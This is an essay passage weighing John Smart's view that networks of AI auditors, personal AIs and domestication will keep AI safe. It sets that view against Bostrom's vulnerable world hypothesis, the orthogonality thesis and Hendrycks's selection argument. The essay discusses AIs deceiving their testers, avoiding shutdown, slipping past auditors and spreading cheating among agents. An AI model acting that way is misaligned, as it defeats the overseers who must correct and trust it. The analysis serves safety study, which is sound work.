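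Bostrom makes a related argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His example is a world in which anyone could easily have made a nuclear weapon. Physicists in the 1930s did not yet know that it would be hard. Artificial intelligence could also be disastrous on first use.

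Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

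Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives an example of how such a danger could stay hidden. A hypothetical planet has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and once someone learned enough chemistry to start a hot enough fire, it might spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but if the example works, a civilisation there could have a perfect safety record for thousands of years without developing any immunity to such a fire.

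A defender of Smart can reply that people also learn from disasters that haven't happened. Before the first nuclear test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations indicated that it would not. Kemp counts at least a dozen occasions on which the world came frighteningly close to nuclear war. He credits diplomacy in the 1980s with helping to cut stockpiles by around 80%, although he says they are now growing again. In these cases people learned through foresight and near misses, which supports Smart's optimism about civilisation more than his claim that catastrophes drive the improvement.

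Defences can also make an invention less dangerous. Nielsen points out that fire is much easier to live with in a society with fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and safety laws. Similarly, whether a new germ causes a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it meets. Whether an invention is a black ball therefore depends on the defences that exist when it is invented. Bostrom accepts that timing matters, and recommends speeding up protective technologies while slowing down dangerous ones. Some black balls would also leave survivors, because his hypothesis includes devastation short of extinction.

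The hypothesis is very hard to test, because it concerns every technology that people might ever invent, and no number of safe inventions would refute it. Nielsen agrees that it can't be tested in the usual way, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, given what we know about nuclear weapons and pandemics.

The remedy is also alarming. Bostrom says that stabilising a vulnerable world could require strong global governance and surveillance close enough to catch anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. In one scenario, everybody wears a monitoring device called a "freedom tag". A government with that power could become a permanent tyranny. Such a tyranny would be an existential catastrophe and would resemble the centrally controlled future that Smart wants people to prevent. Bostrom presents the remedy as an extreme measure. Nielsen wonders whether people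 could design surveillance that protects liberty, but doesn't offer a design. These are strong reasons to look for other remedies, but they don't reduce the danger.

Smart's and Bostrom's views are closer here than they first appear. Smart predicts that civilisations become more self-regulating as they advance, which is one way of leaving the semi-anarchic condition, and Bostrom's hypothesis allows for that. They disagree about whether it will happen reliably and soon enough.

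### How fast must the risk fall?

A simple model makes this disagreement exact. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, not a forecast, and neither Smart nor Bostrom proposed it. Let r₁ be the risk of human extinction in the first century, r₂ the risk in the second if people survive the first, and so on. The chance of surviving n centuries is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

If the risk starts at 10% per century and never changes, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If the risk halves every century, the chance is about 81%. The risk could also fall more slowly, to half its original level in the second century, a third in the third and a quarter in the fourth.

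| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 1,000 centuries | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | almost 0% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 74% | 47% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row, each century is safer than the one before, but extinction is still certain eventually because the sum of all the risks grows without limit. As long as no single century's risk is 100%, the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if that sum converges, meaning that it approaches a finite limit. When the risk halves each century, the sum approaches 20%.

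Smart therefore has to show not only that civilisation keeps getting safer, but that the risk to humanity itself, and not just to the wider network, falls quickly enough, including the risk from dangers nobody has met yet. Suppose that known risks halve every century, but that each century also brings a separate 1% chance of a new invention that kills everyone. This added risk lowers the chance of surviving ten centuries only from 81% to 74%, but it lowers the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries to about 1 in 28,000. Long-run survival therefore requires the danger from new threats to shrink towards zero, however good people become at handling familiar ones.

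There is little sign of such a pattern so far. Nuclear weapons created a danger that no earlier century had faced. Smart could say that the risk must rise before it falls, as it might when a young civilisation gains power faster than self-control. That is possible, but it would make the present an especially dangerous time.

Early precautions matter even if Smart is right. In the halving model, the first century accounts for 10 of the roughly 19 percentage points of risk over ten centuries. Cutting that first risk from 10% to 5%, and changing nothing else, raises the chance of surviving ten centuries from 81% to 86%. If the risk stays at 10% in every later century, the same precaution raises it only from 35% to 37%. Early precautions are worth more if risk declines, as Smart expects, because the people they save face less danger afterwards.

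This assumes that the precautions don't slow the growth of defences. Suppose they cut this century's risk to 5% but postpone the original sequence by a century, so that the risks run 5%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. The chance of surviving ten centuries would then be 77%, lower than the 81% without precautions. If stress builds immunity, as Smart believes, a precaution that prevented all learning could reduce the chance of survival in this way. Safety research, small-scale trials and protective technologies avoid the problem because they let people learn about a danger before facing it in full.

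## Artificial intelligence: will defences grow with the danger?

Smart expects AI to become the most complex part of the network, so his claims about safety matter most for AI. He has also made predictions about AI that include dates, so people can compare them with what happened.

### Two decades of forecasts

In his 2003 Stanford talk, Smart put the technological singularity at around 2060. According to Chou, he expected people to start talking to computers in ordinary language between 2020 and 2040, which was a good forecast. He thought machines would become strongly autonomous from about 2050, when safety and oversight would be a central concern. People would find these machines harder to understand, but the machines would be "rapidly self-correcting" and the first self-aware AIs would be "highly ethically constrained".

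The news site Improve the News attributes a stronger claim to Smart, that AIs "will be, must be, far more ethical than us" because they can learn so much more. The site dates the remark to 1 January 2003 but gives no source, so the wording and date are uncertain.

Smart was connecting technology with catastrophe by 2004. In *More Things Change*, the investor Steve Jurvetson (2004) listed the claims Smart made on a conference panel that October, including "Catastrophes accelerate societal immunity. The network always wins." Smart also said that technology learns 100 million times faster than people do, and that humans are catalysts of its development but don't control it.

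In 2021 Smart told Tolley that general AI, meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence, was "still many decades away". At the time, he was working out how to make it safe. *Danko Nikolic and John Smart on AI, Practopoiesis, and Autopoiesis* (Danaylov, 2022) describes a series of articles Smart was co-writing, which argued that safe AI would have to imitate both brains and the way genes build bodies.

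In January 2025 Smart (2025) still thought that the only way to build advanced, trustworthy AI was to recreate the intelligence, emotions, immunity and ethics that evolution had produced. He expected only incremental progress over the next ten years, and thought that truly self-improving AI would need discoveries in neuroscience and genetics first. He feared an "adaptive valley" in the meantime, in which life gets worse before it gets better because most people hand over skills and decisions to primitive AIs that they don't control.

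About a year later, Smart (2026) had clearly abandoned his forecast of a slow decade. He announced that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, had begun. His essay is dated January 2026 but discusses news from 5 February, when OpenAI said that a version of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped debug its own training. Whether that counts as recursive self-improvement depends on how much of the work people still do.

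Many others also underestimated AI, so the mistake about timing is forgivable. But the change undermines his earlier reason for confidence. He had thought nobody could build advanced AI without copying the brain's emotions and ethics, in which case capability and safety would arrive together. Developers instead built very capable systems without such deep imitation of biology. Smart could reply that these systems absorbed some human ethics by learning from human writing. That may be true, but learning to describe ethical behaviour is easier than acquiring a reliable motive to behave ethically.

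Smart's forecasts moved by decades, but his expectation that AI would turn out well hardly changed. If defences need time to develop, faster progress in AI should have made him less confident.

### How the network is supposed to police AI

In the 2026 essay, Smart says people are domesticating AI much as they domesticated animals, by keeping the systems that work well with humans and retiring the ones they can't fix. He thinks "fragile, hallucinating or rogue AIs" are useless to the network, so the same pressures that make AI more capable also make it more accountable.

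People also increasingly use AIs to audit other AIs for bias, deception and weak security. Smart describes the result as an emerging immune system. He expects cybersecurity to rely on many AI agents acting locally, as a body relies on vast numbers of immune cells. He thinks ethics is already emerging in groups of AIs, as it did in groups of people.

The last safeguard is a balance between two kinds of AI. Companies and governments run large central systems, while individuals control personal AIs that act on their behalf and according to their values. Millions of personal AIs resist any central AI that tries to seize too much power, and the central systems use their much greater computing power to help detect and stop personal AIs that turn malicious.

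Smart bases this balance on his 95/5 rule. In 2021 he used the rule mainly to divide unpredictable change from predictable change. In 2026 he also applied it to control, claiming that about 95% of a healthy system is under local control and about 5% under central control. The rule doesn't include a way to measure control, which matters because someone who holds 5% of the computers but can switch off the rest has most of the power.

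Smart expects personal AIs to grow strong enough for their role because, by his account of figures from the research group Epoch AI, local computing power for AI is growing 20-fold a year and central computing power only fivefold. He also says Epoch expects local AI to overtake central AI in capability by 2031. At those growth rates, the ratio of local to central computing power quadruples every year and so grows about 1,000-fold in five years. If capability simply followed computing power, local AI would therefore have started 2026 with about a thousandth of central AI's power. Personal AIs could then do little to restrain central ones for most of those five years, when he says the most important choices are being made.

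Even after 2031, a million small models wouldn't necessarily match one large one. They would have to detect the same threat and coordinate against it. Smart suggests that they could do this politically, with 3.5% of the population directing their AIs to boycott a corrupt company or flood a regulator with valid legal arguments. He takes the figure from research on nonviolent movements, and says no government has withstood a movement that mobilised that share of the population. But people in those movements gave up time and often took risks. Directing software agents takes much less time and risk, so it is weaker evidence of public support, and people with bad aims could do it too.

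Smart's more modest advice to individuals is to use AI in "regular, small, controlled doses", for example by asking it for the strongest argument against something they believe. He hopes this will strengthen their thinking, since he thinks moderate stress builds capacity. The advice is sensible for individuals because they can choose how much they use AI, but nobody chooses how much society as a whole is exposed to it.

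He also recommends consulting at least two competing AIs before any critical decision, and pausing if they disagree. This works best if they make different mistakes. Suppose two AIs each get 100 out of 1,000 decisions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about ten. If similar training data leads them to make the same 80 mistakes, the rule will miss at least those 80.

Smart also compares the arrival of general AI to the emergence of cells or brains, according to The Trajectory, a podcast about what might come after humanity. In the 2026 essay he adds the reassurance that older networks don't disappear when new ones emerge. But this is reassuring only about networks, not about any one species in them, and in 2021 Smart could not see "how biology remains influential for much longer".

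### Does intelligence bring ethics?

If AIs must become more ethical as they learn more, most of these safeguards are unnecessary. Bostrom (2006) accepts part of this idea in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*. He says a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at ethics to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but its designers would determine its original goals.

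Bostrom later used the term "orthogonality thesis" for the general idea that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. His best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand ethics better than any philosopher but use that understanding only to predict what people will do. Many goals would also give an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it achieve those goals.

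The thesis rules out the claim that advanced AIs *must* be ethical merely because they are intelligent. It doesn't show that they will probably be dangerous, because it concerns only what is possible.

The AI pioneer John McCarthy argued that intelligent beings everywhere would come to think alike because they all face the same laws of mathematics, physics and logic. Tolley noted in 2021 that this might support Smart's belief in universal goodness, but he doubted that it applied to social life, which those laws hardly constrain. A selfish AI need not fail the way a bridge does when its engineer gets the physics wrong.

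Smart answered by distinguishing features that all advanced minds share from those that only most share. He thought ethics included some of each, and that good networks could police the exceptions. This claim is weaker than "must be", and Bostrom's thesis doesn't refute it. It also means safety depends on how well the policing works.

Human history supports Smart only in part. Baldi and Segerie, in *The parallels between natural and artificial intelligence safety*, point out that natural intelligence has not been safe, and that nature and people have both added several layers of defence against it. So defences can accumulate, as Smart says, but intelligence alone did not supply enough of them. Laws and police work partly because no individual can overpower everyone else, which may not be true of an advanced AI.

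### Domestication or natural selection?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, uses evolution to reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Smart's. Natural selection occurs when individuals vary, pass on their traits, and spread more or less successfully because of those traits. AI meets all three conditions because models differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and the more successful ones attract more users and money. Companies and armies under pressure to compete may give AIs more power and spend less on safety. Hendrycks expects AIs that deceive people or gain influence to spread under these conditions, even if nobody wants them to. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes how he applies this argument to OpenAI, which sidelined its nonprofit arm and joined the competition to develop AI.

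In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs can evolve, but think he has the wrong kind of selection in mind. Wild animals compete without anyone planning the result, whereas AI developers can plan ahead and select for traits such as docility and obedience. Even a fiercely competitive market might favour those traits, since few customers want an AI that works against them. But Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs could be gravely dangerous if they went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

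Their argument supports Smart's comparison with domestication but is hard to reconcile with his 95/5 rule. Domestication needs someone who can stop a bad animal from breeding. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall every copy of a model that people have downloaded. Smart could answer that people domesticated dogs without any central authority, because each owner had reasons to keep the friendly ones. Owners would likewise have reason to reject an AI that annoys them, but not one that faithfully helps them harm others.

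Events in 2026 bear on each of Smart's mechanisms, although none of the studies was designed to test his ideas. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

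Suppose that 20 of 100 models are deceptive, and that tests catch 15 of them but miss the five most skilful deceivers. Retiring the 15 cuts the share of deceptive models from 20% to about 6%. But if developers build the next generation from the models that passed, they may be selecting for skilful deception as well as honesty. Dog breeders didn't face this problem on the same scale, because wolves couldn't work out what the breeders were testing for.

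### Good behaviour in groups

Smart's claim that ethics is emerging in groups of AIs is harder to assess, because his essay gives no examples. He relies on a comparison with people, but groups of people can spread bad habits as well as good ones.

If AIs learn from one another, bad behaviour can grow like a disease when it spreads faster than the group corrects it. Suppose 100 agents in a very large network start cheating, and every ten cheating agents lead five others to copy them before they are stopped. The next rounds add 50 cheats, then 25, and the total never passes 200. If every ten lead twelve others to cheat, the next rounds add 120, 144 and 173, and cheating keeps growing while there are plenty of honest agents left to copy it.

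A decent majority at the start is therefore not enough. Adding more AI auditors helps only if they stop cheats sooner. Copies of the same model may not, because an argument that persuades one copy to cheat may also persuade the copy that audits it. Auditors built by different developers would be safer, just as Smart's advice to consult two AIs works best when the two have different weaknesses.

Smart says the most important protection is to avoid any fixed set of laws, policies or AI designs, and to support self-organising checks and balances. Fixed rules do go out of date, and a single AI design used everywhere would have the same flaws everywhere. But when nobody is responsible for a problem, everyone can leave it to someone else. Smart's theory gives the central 5% a critical role, so it is compatible with making somebody clearly responsible for safety.

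### Weak points in the immune system

Smart admits that personal AIs, which are supposed to keep the central ones in check, are poorly defended. The best of them, he writes in the 2026 essay, are open-source models that run on people's own devices and "have very little security today". An attacker who took over millions of them could turn them against the people they were meant to protect.

He expects that people will soon also run personal AIs in secure private clouds provided by the major AI companies. That might keep attackers out, but the personal AIs would run on computers owned by the companies they are supposed to restrain. If a company could switch off millions of them, they would do little to restrain it.

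Smart answers that these are only first-generation systems. In his "adaptation curve", the first generation of a technology is often dehumanising, the second often remains so, and the third can improve people's lives if they design it well and make good choices. His examples include the first cities, factories and social networks. The curve is plausible for those because people lived through the bad versions and could correct them, but they could not correct irreversible harm done by an early AI.

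Smart has also changed his view of how fast personal AIs will mature. In January 2025 he expected them to be weak and little used for at least a decade. If that forecast proves more accurate than his 2026 one, central systems will go without this check for even longer.

AI could still strengthen cybersecurity by searching software for flaws, and it would help most before anyone uses it. At that stage, defenders only have to find a flaw and change the design. Once the software is in use, they have to repair a huge number of systems, while attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Faster AI helps both sides find flaws, but it can't make every owner install an update.

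### Would anyone notice?

An immune system has to recognise a threat before it can respond. Smart says that AI auditors look for, among other things, a proven record of safe behaviour. But a good record can mean either that an AI has no harmful aims or that it has such aims but has been too weak to act on them. If AIs are safe only because they can't yet do much harm, they will become less safe as they become more capable, unless the defences improve too.

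Smart also advises people to support AI companies that are open about their work, study how their models behave and treat those models well. Openness would let outsiders check for dangers that a company had missed or kept quiet about. He thinks good treatment is practical as well as ethical, because a "happy" ecosystem is a safe one. Good treatment may make an AI safer if it would resent mistreatment, but a well-treated AI could still have aims that conflict with people's.

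Smart's plan to have AIs audit other AIs may help, since human reviewers can't read everything that fast systems produce. But the auditors need testing too. Researchers can deliberately train models with hidden faults and count how many the auditors find, so they can learn from failures without waiting for a disaster. The hard part is making the planted faults resemble those of a model that is more capable than its auditors and is trying not to be caught.
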